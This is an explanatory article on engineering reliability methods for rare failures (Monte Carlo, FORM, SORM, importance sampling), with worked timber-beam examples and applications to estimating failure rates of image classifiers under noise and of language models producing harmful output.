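# What engineering reliability methods for rare failures offer machine learning safety estimation

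## Failure probabilities and why plain random testing cannot measure them

Structural reliability engineering estimates how likely a building, a bridge or another structure is to fail. Engineers cannot build enough copies of a structure to count failures, so they treat the loads and materials as random quantities, feed them into a mechanical model, and compute how often the simulated structure fails. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ as the range of failure probabilities in the reliability literature. Over several decades, engineers have developed methods that estimate such small probabilities with far fewer model runs than plain random testing would need. Researchers have since applied these methods to image classifiers, driving systems and language models, which also fail rarely but are used at a scale where rare failures matter.

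The simplest version of the problem has two random numbers. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, a course text for Norwegian engineering students, works through the example of a timber beam that spans 10 metres and carries an evenly spread load. The first random number, S, is the bending moment that the load causes at mid-span, where it is largest. The second, R, is the bending moment that the beam can resist, and the beam fails if S reaches R. R depends on the strength of the timber and on the cross-section, which is 300 mm wide and has a height that the designer chooses. In this example, timber strength varies from piece to piece with a standard deviation of 15% of its mean, and the heaviest load in 50 years has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean.

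Engineers express this with a limit state function: a number g(x), computed from the random inputs x, that is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. For the beam, g = R − S. The failure region is the set of all inputs with g(x) ≤ 0, and the failure probability is the share of the input distribution that lies inside it:

p = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0,

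where f is the probability density of the inputs. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert body that publishes a model code for such calculations, uses the same convention in JCSS's *Annex C*. Some authors, Zuev among them, flip the sign and count a failure when g rises above a threshold.

The failure probability p depends on g only through the boundary g = 0, and as Köhler points out, many functions share the same boundary. For example, R − S and R/S − 1 change sign at the same place, so they give the same p. But they take different values away from the boundary, and several of the faster methods use those values for guidance, so the choice of g can affect how those methods perform.

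For the beam, the integral has an exact solution if R and S are independent and normally distributed. R − S is then also normal, and p = Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and β = (μ_R − μ_S)/√(σ_R² + σ_S²) is the reliability index. In this simple case, β is the number of standard deviations between the average safety margin and zero. At a height of 781 mm, which minimises the expected cost in Köhler's example, β is 3.36 and the beam has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of failing within 50 years. At 840 mm, β is about 3.8 and the chance is about 7 in 100,000. The risk is more than five times lower at the greater height, but a test of a few hundred beams would almost certainly miss the difference.

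Real structures seldom allow a formula like this. The value of g usually comes from a finite element calculation, a simulation that divides the structure into many small pieces, and nobody can write down the failure region in advance. Evaluating g over a grid of inputs is also impractical, because a grid with n intervals for each of d inputs has nᵈ cells. Zuev notes that problems with around 1,000 inputs are not unusual, and ten intervals per input would then give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells.

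### What it costs to count failures

Plain Monte Carlo avoids the grid. It draws N random inputs from f, runs the model on each, and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate of p. Its error follows in a few lines, which Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, also set out. Score each trial 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent scores has the same mean and a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

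relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however many trials it takes to observe them. For p = 10⁻⁶, that means N = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.1²) = 10⁸ trials, which is also Köhler's figure. At one second per trial, this is about three years of computing. An error of 1% would take a hundred times longer.

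A timber column example in the same course text illustrates the formula. A million simulated columns produced 64 failures, a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, while ten million gave 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the larger run is about right, the smaller one should have produced 72 failures with a standard deviation of 8 or 9, so its estimate was off by roughly one standard deviation. Spreading the samples evenly over the range of each input (Latin hypercube sampling) reduces the number needed, but only modestly. On a different problem, with p = 0.0013, Köhler needed about 40,000 samples with this method and about 77,000 with plain Monte Carlo. Halving the number of samples is useful, but when plain Monte Carlo would take 10⁸ runs of a slow model, the number has to fall by a factor of thousands.

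Plain Monte Carlo has one great advantage, which is that its error formula includes neither the number of inputs nor the shape of the failure region. Beck and Zuev remark that even a fractal-like region would not be a problem. The method needs only independent samples from the right distribution and a way to tell failure from success. Zuev notes that engineers therefore still use it to check other methods, even though it takes too much computation for routine work.

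Most tests of a well-built system end with no failures. The estimated failure probability is then zero, and the error formula is no use. But N clean trials still give an upper limit on the true probability p. The chance of seeing no failure in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−Np), which drops to 5% when Np reaches 3 (more exactly 2.996). A tester can therefore exclude any p above 3/N at 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean trials show only that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁶ takes three million clean trials, and even then the true value could be 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹².

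A Bayesian calculation gives about the same limit. Beck and Zuev start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing. After N trials without a failure, the updated distribution for p is Beta(1, N + 1), so there is a 95% probability that p is below roughly 3/N. A uniform prior is an odd starting point for a competently designed beam, since it makes a failure rate above 90% as likely as one below 10%. A tester who starts out more confident that the beam is safe will get a lower limit, but that limit will rest partly on the prior and not only on the trials.

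### Standard normal space

The inputs to a structural model come in different units and follow different distributions, so many of the faster methods begin by putting them all on one scale. They convert a normally distributed input x to u = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is its mean and σ its standard deviation. A value of u = 2 is two standard deviations above average, whether x was a load or a strength. For inputs with other distributions, the methods match percentiles. A wind load at the 99th percentile of its own distribution becomes 2.33, because 2.33 is the 99th percentile of the standard normal. Inputs that depend on one another take more work, for which Zuev names the Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations. The transformed inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and engineers call the space of these variables standard normal space.

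For the 781 mm beam the average resistance is 811 kilonewton-metres and the average bending moment from the load is 301. In the new coordinates the limit state function becomes

g = 510 + 122 u_R − 90 u_S,

and the failure boundary g = 0 is a straight line. Its distance from the origin is 510/√(122² + 90²) = 3.36, which is β again. The origin stands for an average beam under an average load, and probability density falls with distance from it at the same rate in every direction. The closest point on the boundary is therefore the most likely failure; engineers call it the design point, and the first-order reliability method starts from it.

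### The targets in building codes

Building codes set their targets as values of β. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), one of the European standards for structural design, lists recommended minimum values for three reliability classes. The probabilities in brackets follow from p = Φ(−β).

| Class | Typical buildings | β over 1 year | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Farm storage, greenhouses | 4.2 (1.3 × 10⁻⁵) | 3.3 (4.8 × 10⁻⁴) |
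| RC2 | Homes, offices | 4.7 (1.3 × 10⁻⁶) | 3.8 (7.2 × 10⁻⁵) |
| RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 (1.0 × 10⁻⁷) | 4.3 (8.5 × 10⁻⁶) |

The two β columns express nearly the same requirement over different periods. A yearly failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ adds up to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ over 50 years, close to the 50-year figure for homes and offices, provided that each year's worst load is independent of the others.

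The second generation of the Eurocodes leaves these numbers roughly unchanged. *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee, gives 3.8 as the "central" reference value and leaves the final choice to national authorities. The new code for concrete structures also uses 3.8 over 50 years, according to *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026). The yearly failure probability targets in JCSS's *Target Reliability* depend on both the harm a failure would do and the cost of extra safety. They run from about 10⁻³, where the harm is small and extra safety is expensive, to about 10⁻⁶, where the harm is great and extra safety is cheap. The target for the most common case is 10⁻⁵.

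Designers rarely calculate β themselves. They typically multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, and check that the structure still holds. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculates how close this comes to the target in 810 design cases. The weighted average β over 50 years was between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three permitted rules for combining loads the designer follows. Under the rule with the best average, β in individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and about 3 in a million. BSI describes such calculated probabilities as "notional", meant for comparing designs, not forecasting collapses.

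### The same terms for machine learning

An image classifier computes a score for each class it knows. Its margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. This margin is already a limit state function, because it is positive when the classifier is right and zero or negative when it is wrong (counting a tie as a failure). The trained network takes the place of the beam, with its strength fixed, and random noise in the image takes the place of the load. The failure probability is the share of noisy versions of an image that the network gets wrong. Testers can run the same network that will go into use, whereas a finite element model of a beam only approximates the real structure.

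A language model also needs a judge, which may be a set of rules or another model, to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a judge model that scores the harmfulness of an answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. One could define g as 0.75 minus the score, but treating the verdict as yes or no is simpler. Either way, g changes in jumps, whereas the beam's g changes gradually.

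Language models add a second source of chance. They normally write an answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities computed at that step, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. Angell and colleagues therefore separate the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs. With random inputs, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the failure probability is the chance that a prompt drawn from some distribution leads to failure. With random outputs, the prompt is fixed, and the failure probability is the chance that the model generates a bad answer to it. For some of the prompts they tried, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts, so a test that tries each prompt once is unlikely to catch such failures.

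A tester who can run the model and read its probabilities knows the distribution of outputs exactly, because the model computes the probability of each output. The tester has to get a distribution of inputs from another source.

Both kinds of chance contribute to the overall failure rate, which is the probability of a bad answer averaged over all the prompts people send. A rate of 10⁻⁶ could mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that every prompt fails one time in a million. Plain random testing would return the same count in both cases, although only the first has a specific bad prompt for a developer to find.

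Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a harmful-answer rate of 10⁻⁶ will give an average of about one harmful answer a day if it receives a million queries daily. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. At a billion queries a day, the same rate gives about a thousand harmful answers. The Eurocode figure for an office building is also close to 10⁻⁶, but it covers a whole year, whereas the model's rate applies to each query. A harmful answer is usually much less serious than the collapse of an office building, so the two do not call for the same target. Measuring the model's rate to within 10% by plain sampling would still take 10⁸ answers, each assessed by the judge. At a million queries a day, the model takes 100 days to produce that many answers for all its users.

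## First- and second-order reliability methods

The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the failure boundary with a plane that touches it at the design point. For a plane at distance β from the origin of standard normal space, the failure probability is exactly Φ(−β), so FORM only has to find the design point. The number of evaluations of g it needs hardly depends on how small p is. Chiron (2023), in a doctoral thesis on problems with many inputs, says FORM takes fewer than a hundred evaluations when the gradient is available. The second-order method (SORM) replaces the boundary with a curved surface and needs more evaluations. Researchers completed the theory of both methods in the 1980s, and *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes them as perhaps still the most important results behind modern design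 codes.

### Finding the design point

Hasofer and Lind proposed β, the distance from the origin to the boundary, in 1974. Earlier reliability indices divided the average of g by its standard deviation, using the slope of g at the average inputs. For the 781 mm beam, that rule gives 3.36 if g = R − S and 1.88 if g = R/S − 1, although both functions describe the same failures. β is the same for both. *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) identifies this invariance as Hasofer and Lind's advance.

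Let G(u) be the limit state function written in the standard normal coordinates u, and let ‖u‖ be the distance of u from the origin. Rackwitz and Fiessler published the usual search for the design point u* in 1978:

1. Transform the inputs to standard normal space and choose a starting point u₀, often the origin.
2. At the current point uₖ, compute G(uₖ) and its gradient ∇G(uₖ), the list of slopes of G with respect to each input.
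3. Pretend that G is linear with these slopes. The boundary is then a plane, and the next point is the point of that plane closest to the origin:

   uₖ₊₁ = [∇G(uₖ)·uₖ − G(uₖ)] / ‖∇G(uₖ)‖² × ∇G(uₖ).

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until u stops moving and G(u) is zero. Then β = ‖u*‖, and the estimate of the failure probability is Φ(−β).

For the beam, G is exactly linear, so the first step from the origin lands on the design point, u_R = −2.71 and u_S = 2.00. The most likely failure is therefore a beam 2.7 standard deviations weaker than average under a load 2 standard deviations heavier than average. Both bending moments are then 481 kilonewton-metres. The direction of the design point also shows which input matters more. Scaled to length 1, it has squared components of 0.65 for the timber and 0.35 for the load, so the timber accounts for about two thirds of the variance of g. Engineers call the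 unsquared components α-factors. Papaioannou and Straub (2024) note in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* that engineers widely use these factors to rank inputs.

A curved boundary takes more steps. One of Papaioannou and Straub's test problems has two inputs and

G = 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)².

From the origin, the update formula gives (−0.49, 4.95), then (−2.25, 3.78), (−2.71, 1.15) and (−2.74, 0.97). The last point is the design point to within rounding, with β = 2.91.

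The search does not always converge. Its behaviour near the design point depends on the boundary's curvature κ, which is one over the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary there, positive if the boundary bends away from the origin and negative if it bends towards it. Each full step multiplies the remaining sideways error by about −βκ. In the example, βκ is about −0.11, so the error shrinks roughly ninefold per step. If βκ is greater than 1, the search swings from side to side in growing steps. This fits Roudak and colleagues' (2022) report that the method is often very fast but can diverge when g is highly nonlinear. *Two improved algorithms for reliability analysis* describes a remedy that Liu and Der Kiureghian proposed in 1991. The remedy keeps the direction of each step but controls its length, using a score that combines the value of G with how far u is from pointing along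 the gradient.

Gradient searches still often diverge when there are many inputs, the boundary is strongly concave or g is not smooth, according to das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António (2023) in *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem*. They instead use an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate points through selection and random changes. They had earlier checked it on 42 composite shell designs with known β.

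Computing the gradient can also take many model runs. If the model returns only the value of g, the usual method is to change each input slightly in turn, so a model with 1,000 inputs needs 1,001 runs for every step.

### Replacing the plane by a curved surface

Lecture notes by Song, of Seoul National University, give the classical argument for using the plane as an approximation. Probability density falls off quickly outward from the design point or sideways along the plane, so an approximation that is accurate around that point should be good.

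This often works when there are few inputs. Papaioannou and Straub tested FORM on a steel frame that can collapse in four ways, with three random strengths and one random load. FORM gave a failure probability of 5.57 × 10⁻⁴, and plain Monte Carlo with 10⁸ samples gave 5.32 × 10⁻⁴. For a beam propped by a brittle bar, the corresponding figures were 2.61 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.22 × 10⁻⁴. In both problems, every limit state function is linear in the physical quantities. The boundaries are curved in standard normal space only because the strengths in both problems and the load on the frame are lognormal, which makes the transformation to that space nonlinear.

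SORM takes the curvature into account. Rotate the coordinates so that the design point lies on the last axis, and let v₁, …, vₙ₋₁ be the sideways coordinates. Near the design point, the boundary is approximately

uₙ = β + s, where s = ½(κ₁v₁² + … + κₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁²),

and κ₁, …, κₙ₋₁ are its curvatures in the n − 1 sideways directions. Breitung's formula of 1984 then corrects the FORM estimate:

p ≈ Φ(−β) × (1 + βκ₁)^(−1/2) × … × (1 + βκₙ₋₁)^(−1/2).

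The formula comes from a short calculation. At a given sideways position, failure requires uₙ to exceed β + s, and the probability of this is Φ(−(β + s)). If β is large and s is small, this is close to Φ(−β)e^(−βs). The average of e^(−βκv²/2) over a standard normal v is (1 + βκ)^(−1/2), and the averages multiply because the sideways coordinates are independent. Failure is less likely than FORM estimates if the boundary bends away from the origin (κ > 0), and more likely if it bends towards the origin. *Second order reliability method*, from the manual of the reliability software package FFPACK, warns that the formula is for large β.

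SORM can also fail completely. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) mentions that SORM expressions may contain singularities. In Breitung's formula, a singularity occurs when βκ = −1 for some direction. The boundary in that direction follows a circle centred on the origin, so no single point is closest and the expansion has no unique centre.

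The curvatures come from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of G, which has 500,500 distinct entries for 1,000 inputs. *Surrogate assisted active subspace and active subspace assisted surrogate* (2021) reports results for both methods on a strongly nonlinear test function with 100 inputs. FORM used 422 evaluations and gave a failure probability of 0.61, while SORM used 5,150 and gave 0.005. The errors reported for β imply a true value of about 0.018, so SORM came much closer than FORM, but its estimate was still less than a third of the true value. Plain Monte Carlo with 5,150 samples would have had a relative error of about 10%. However, failure is not rare in this problem, so it is an unfavorable test for methods designed for small probabilities.

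### Several design points

The parabola in Papaioannou and Straub's two-input problem comes close to the origin on both sides. Besides the design point at distance 2.91, it has a second local minimum of distance from the origin, 3.09, at (2.92, 1.04). A search that starts at (1, 0) instead of the origin converges to this second point. FORM then estimates the failure probability as Φ(−3.09), or about 0.99 × 10⁻³, while the true value is 3.02 × 10⁻³. Starting at the origin gives 1.83 × 10⁻³, which is still about 40% too low because it leaves out the other side. In both cases the search converges in a few steps, and its output gives no sign that anything is missing.

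When an engineer knows all the important points, FORM can put a plane at each and compute the probability of being beyond at least one plane. This calculation needs only the planes' distances and the angles between them. In Papaioannou and Straub's two-point example, it gives 2.82 × 10⁻³. Applying Breitung's formula at each point and adding the results gives 2.98 × 10⁻³, about 1% below the Monte Carlo figure.

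Finding all the points is harder. Chiron describes a method that Der Kiureghian and Dakessian proposed in 1998. After each search, they add a smooth bump to G around the point just found, so that the area around it counts as safe, and search again from the opposite side of the origin. They stop when the search returns a point on the edge of a bump they added. This works well in two-dimensional illustrations with four failure regions, but with many inputs and an unknown number of regions, it doesn't prove that every point has been found.

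Neither method provides an error estimate, even when there is only one design point. Plain Monte Carlo gives its relative error along with its answer, but the error of FORM depends on the shape of the boundary away from the design point, which the search does not explore. Chiron considers the lack of an error estimate the main weakness of both methods.

### An example with 1,000 inputs

The shape of the boundary away from the design point matters most when there are many inputs. Take 1,000 independent standard normal inputs and let the system fail when

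x₁₀₀₀ ≥ 4 + 0.005 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₉₉₉²).

The search steps straight from the origin to the only design point, where x₁₀₀₀ = 4 and all other inputs are 0, and stops there. FORM therefore gives Φ(−4) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The boundary bends away from the origin with a curvature of 0.01 in each of the other 999 directions, so SORM multiplies the FORM estimate by 1.04^(−499.5), or 3.1 × 10⁻⁹, to get 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

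The sum of the 999 squares, Q, follows a chi-squared distribution with 999 degrees of freedom. For a given Q, the failure probability is Φ(−(4 + 0.005Q)), so the exact p is the average of this expression over that distribution. Computing this single integral numerically gives p = 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. FORM overestimates p by a factor of about 4 × 10¹³, and SORM by a factor of about 130,000.

FORM is inaccurate here because Q is never close to 0. Q has a mean of 999 and a standard deviation of 45, so x₁₀₀₀ typically has to reach 9, not 4. SORM represents the boundary exactly, since the boundary is a paraboloid, and its whole error comes from Breitung's formula. The formula replaces Φ(−(β + s)), where s is the extra distance beyond β, with Φ(−β)e^(−βs), which leaves out a factor of roughly e^(−s²/2). This factor is close to 1 when there are few inputs, because s is small, but here s is about 5 and the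 factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. With ten squares in the sum instead of 999, FORM's estimate would be 23% too high and SORM's only about 1% too high.

FORM can also underestimate risk. Changing the plus sign in front of 0.005 to a minus makes the boundary bend towards the origin. The design point and the FORM estimate stay the same, but the system now fails most of the time.

| Failure when x₁₀₀₀ is at least | FORM | SORM | Exact or numerical value |
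|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0.005Q | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 − 0.005Q | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,000 | 0.83 |

In the last row, SORM returns a "probability" of 23,000, which the user can at least see is wrong. The FORM estimate looks reasonable in all three rows.

### Why the design point is untypical

The design point lies on the edge of the failure region, so it is never quite a typical failure. Broccardo and Royset calculate that when this edge is flat, the average failure lies at distance φ(β)/Φ(−β) from the origin in the direction of the design point, where φ is the standard normal density. For the beam, this distance is 3.62, compared with 3.36 for the design point. With two inputs, the difference hardly matters.

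The difference is huge with a thousand inputs, and Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, explain it by the geometry of the space. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is largest at the origin, but the amount of space at distance r grows as rⁿ⁻¹. Their product peaks at r = √(n − 1), and for large n nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around that distance. For n = 1,000, 99.99% of samples lie between 28.9 and 34.4 from the origin, according to Chiron's figures. The region around a design point at distance 4 therefore holds almost no probability, even though it has the highest density of any failures.

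In the example with the plus sign, a typical failure has x₁₀₀₀ at about 8.7 and a Q of about 920, which puts it 31.5 from the origin and about 30 units to the side of the design point. The density there is lower than at the design point by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰, but the volume of the shell more than compensates. FORM extrapolates the boundary's slope at the design point across those 30 units. Density still falls off in every direction from the design point, as the classical argument in Song's notes says, but this no longer implies that most failures lie near that point.

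Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this rules the methods out. Beck and Zuev call FORM and SORM inapplicable to structures under a randomly varying load such as an earthquake, where the load at each moment is a separate input. Katafygiotis and Zuev criticize the use of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* agrees that samples concentrate in a thin shell, but finds that FORM may still work well in many engineering problems with many inputs, although FORM cannot show how accurate its answer is. The middle row of the table supports this view, because a flat boundary gives the right answer with any number of inputs. Having many inputs causes errors only when the boundary is curved, but then even a slight curvature is enough. A curvature of 0.01 is that of a circle with a radius of 100, which would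 look almost straight on a plot of the region around the design point.

A user can test for flatness by sampling. Line sampling, which Chiron traces to a 1988 paper by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz, uses the direction of the design point but doesn't assume that the boundary is a plane. It draws random points perpendicular to that direction, measures the distance c from each point to the boundary along the direction, and averages Φ(−c). If the boundary is flat, every c equals β. In the example, c would be around 9 on the first line, which would show that FORM is wrong. About 2,000 lines would measure the failure probability of 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to within 10%, while plain Monte Carlo would need more than 10²⁰ samples. But the example is unusually favourable because all its failures lie in the direction of the design point. Chiron cautions that with many inputs and a strongly nonlinear g, that direction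 may have little to do with where most failures are.

### The nearest adversarial example

An image classifier has many inputs, at least one per pixel. Suppose a tester adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image that the classifier gets right. Dividing the noise by σ turns it into a standard normal vector, with the original image at the origin. The limit state function is the classifier's margin, and the design point is the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that makes the classifier err. In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model err, so the design point is the nearest adversarial example. If its distance from the original image is d, then β = d/σ and FORM estimates the failure probability as Φ(−d/σ).

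Consider, as an example, a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. If d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, then β = 5 and FORM gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about three misread images in ten million. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, more than five times the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the boundary is flat, failures are still rare because only the component of the noise towards the design point matters, and its standard deviation is 0.1 however many pixels there are. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still have an adversarial example very close by. An attacker can go straight to that example, so Φ(−β) applies only to random noise.

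FORM takes much less computation for a neural network than for most engineering models, because software for training networks computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes about as long as running the network once. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count 1,900 forward and backward passes for their attack on an image, and 9,727 for AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks they compare it with. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 350 million runs to measure a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to within 10%. However, these attacks look for any adversarial example within a set limit, while FORM needs the nearest one, which is harder to find. If an attack stops at a distance of 0.55 when the nearest example is at 0.5, the FORM estimate falls from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, so a 10% error in the distance makes the estimate 15 times too low.

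There are also many boundaries to search. A classifier with ten classes can mistake an image for any of nine others, and one with 1,000 classes, as in the ImageNet collection of photographs, for any of 999. For each wrong class, the gap between its score and the correct class's score can be divided by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. Melamed and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the class with the smallest ratio is the nearest mistake, and that this ratio is d. The ratio is also the length of the first Rackwitz–Fiessler step from the unaltered image when g is the gap between the two scores.

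### How nearly linear networks are

Whether FORM works on a classifier depends on how flat the classifier's boundaries are. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network is exactly linear in a small enough region around an image, because no unit switches between the two behaviors there. Over large distances it is highly nonlinear. Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are almost linear at an intermediate scale, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

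Part of their evidence comes from the attack itself. At the unaltered image, it computes the ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores, then attacks the nine with the smallest ratios. If the gradients changed much on the way to the boundary, these ratios would be a poor guide. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack could break and on several more. For one photograph, it succeeded with a class that ranked only 52nd by score. They also followed the gradient in 100 small steps away from each image, in random and in adversarial directions, and report that a linear approximation predicts the network's output well in both kinds of direction.

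This evidence has limits, some of which are noted in the paper. Multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step attacks, so ordinary classifiers cannot be entirely linear even at this scale. The tested networks came from a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks. Other researchers have found that making a network more linear also makes it more resistant, so these models may be flatter than most. The mathematical proof covers only networks with two layers and smooth units, and only directions in which the training images do not vary.

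Distance is the bigger difficulty for FORM. Linearity up to the nearest adversarial example helps to find the design point, but the boundary would also have to be flat where the noisy images lie, which is much further out. In the worked example, the noisy images are at a distance of 2.8, while the nearest adversarial example is at 0.5. The random steps in Melamed and colleagues' experiments changed no pixel by more than 8/255, or 0.03, on CIFAR-100 and half that on ImageNet, while the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1. Their theory does not cover this noise either, because it requires the length of the change to grow more slowly than √n as the number of pixels n increases, and noise of a fixed σ has length σ√n.

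SORM, the usual next step, adds nothing for ReLU networks. Away from the points where a unit switches on or off, each score is locally a linear function of the pixels, so its second derivatives are zero. The boundary between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces joined at angles. On each piece the curvatures κᵢ are all zero, so every factor in Breitung's formula is 1 and SORM returns the FORM estimate. At the joins the curvatures are undefined. The boundary can still bend a great deal over longer distances, just as a polygon with 1,000 sides is nearly a circle although each side is straight. If flat pieces replaced the smooth surface in the 1,000-input example, the true failure probability would hardly change, but SORM would give 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

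One way around this is a version of SORM that fits a curved surface through several points on the boundary instead of using derivatives. Chiron recommends it where an accurate Hessian is unavailable. It could capture the bending between the flat pieces, but only within the range of the fitted points. Networks with smooth units have a Hessian, with about 308,000 distinct entries for 784 pixels. However, it describes the boundary only near the design point.

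Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, tested FORM, SORM and their own method on classifiers of small images. Their method also starts with an adversarial attack, but it uses the result to choose where to draw samples, then computes the estimate from those samples instead of from an assumed plane.

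## Importance sampling and the search for a good proposal

Tit and Furon's method is a form of importance sampling. A tester draws samples from an altered distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and weights each sample to correct for the change. Unlike FORM and SORM, importance sampling gives an error estimate as well as a failure probability. But both depend on the proposal, and a bad one can make the probability far too low and the estimated error small.

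### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let f be the real probability density of the inputs and q the density of the proposal. The tester draws N samples from q, runs the system on each, and computes

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/q(x).

I(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise, and w(x) is the importance weight. If the proposal makes an input 1,000 times more likely than it really is, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

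The average of I(x)w(x) under the proposal is

∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = p.

The proposal cancels out, so the estimator is unbiased: over many repetitions, its average is the true failure probability. This holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every input on which the system can fail. The choice of proposal affects only the spread around p:

relative error = √((M/p² − 1)/N), where M = ∫ I(x) f(x)²/q(x) dx.

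If q = f, then M = p and the formula reduces to the one for plain Monte Carlo.

The best proposal is q*(x) = I(x)f(x)/p, the real distribution restricted to failures. Every sample from it fails and has weight p, so M = p², the variance is zero, and a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can use it, because its density contains p, the unknown being estimated, and drawing from it requires knowing in advance which inputs fail. Testers instead look for a distribution that resembles q* but is easy to sample and has a density they can compute.

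### One input and one failure region

Suppose the only input, x, is standard normal and the system fails when x is above 4.75. Then the failure probability is p = Φ(−4.75) = 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 10⁸ samples for a relative error of 10%.

A natural proposal is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, centred on the design point, 4.75. Half of its samples fail. The weight is

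w(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x),

which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the boundary and about 100 times smaller at x = 5.75. The integral for M works out as exp(4.75²) × Φ(−9.5) = 6.6 × 10⁻¹², or 6.38 times p². The number of samples for a 10% error is therefore (6.38 − 1)/0.1², or about 540.

This kind of proposal saves more samples as failures get rarer. The number it needs rises roughly in proportion to the distance of the failure boundary from the origin, while plain Monte Carlo needs exponentially more.

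### A failure region that the proposal misses

Suppose the system also fails when x is below −4.80. This second region has a probability of 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the true p to 1.81 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who does not know about the second region uses the same proposal as before and gets an estimate near 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, or 56% of the true value.

The tester can't detect this error from the sample. A draw from the proposal lands below −4.80 with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²², so 540 samples, or even 540 billion, will almost certainly all miss the second region. The relative error computed from the sample is still about 10%, and taking more samples only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value.

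The estimator is still unbiased. In about one of every 3 × 10¹⁸ runs of 540 samples, a sample lands in the second region. Its weight is at least 6 × 10¹⁴, so the run's probability estimate is more than a trillion. These runs bring the long-run average up to the right value, but they are too rare for a tester to see one in practice.

The table gives the number of samples that each proposal really needs for a relative error of 10%.

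| The system fails when | Proposal | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| x > 4.75 | Real distribution (plain Monte Carlo) | 9.8 × 10⁷ |
| x > 4.75 | Normal, centred at 4.75 | 540 |
| x > 4.75 or x < −4.80 | Real distribution (plain Monte Carlo) | 5.5 × 10⁷ |
| x > 4.75 or x < −4.80 | Normal, centred at 4.75 | 9 × 10²² |
| x > 4.75 or x < −4.80 | Equal mixture of normals centred at 4.75 and −4.80 | 550 |
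| x > 4.75 or x < −4.80 | 90% normal centred at 4.75, 10% real distribution | 2.4 × 10⁸ |

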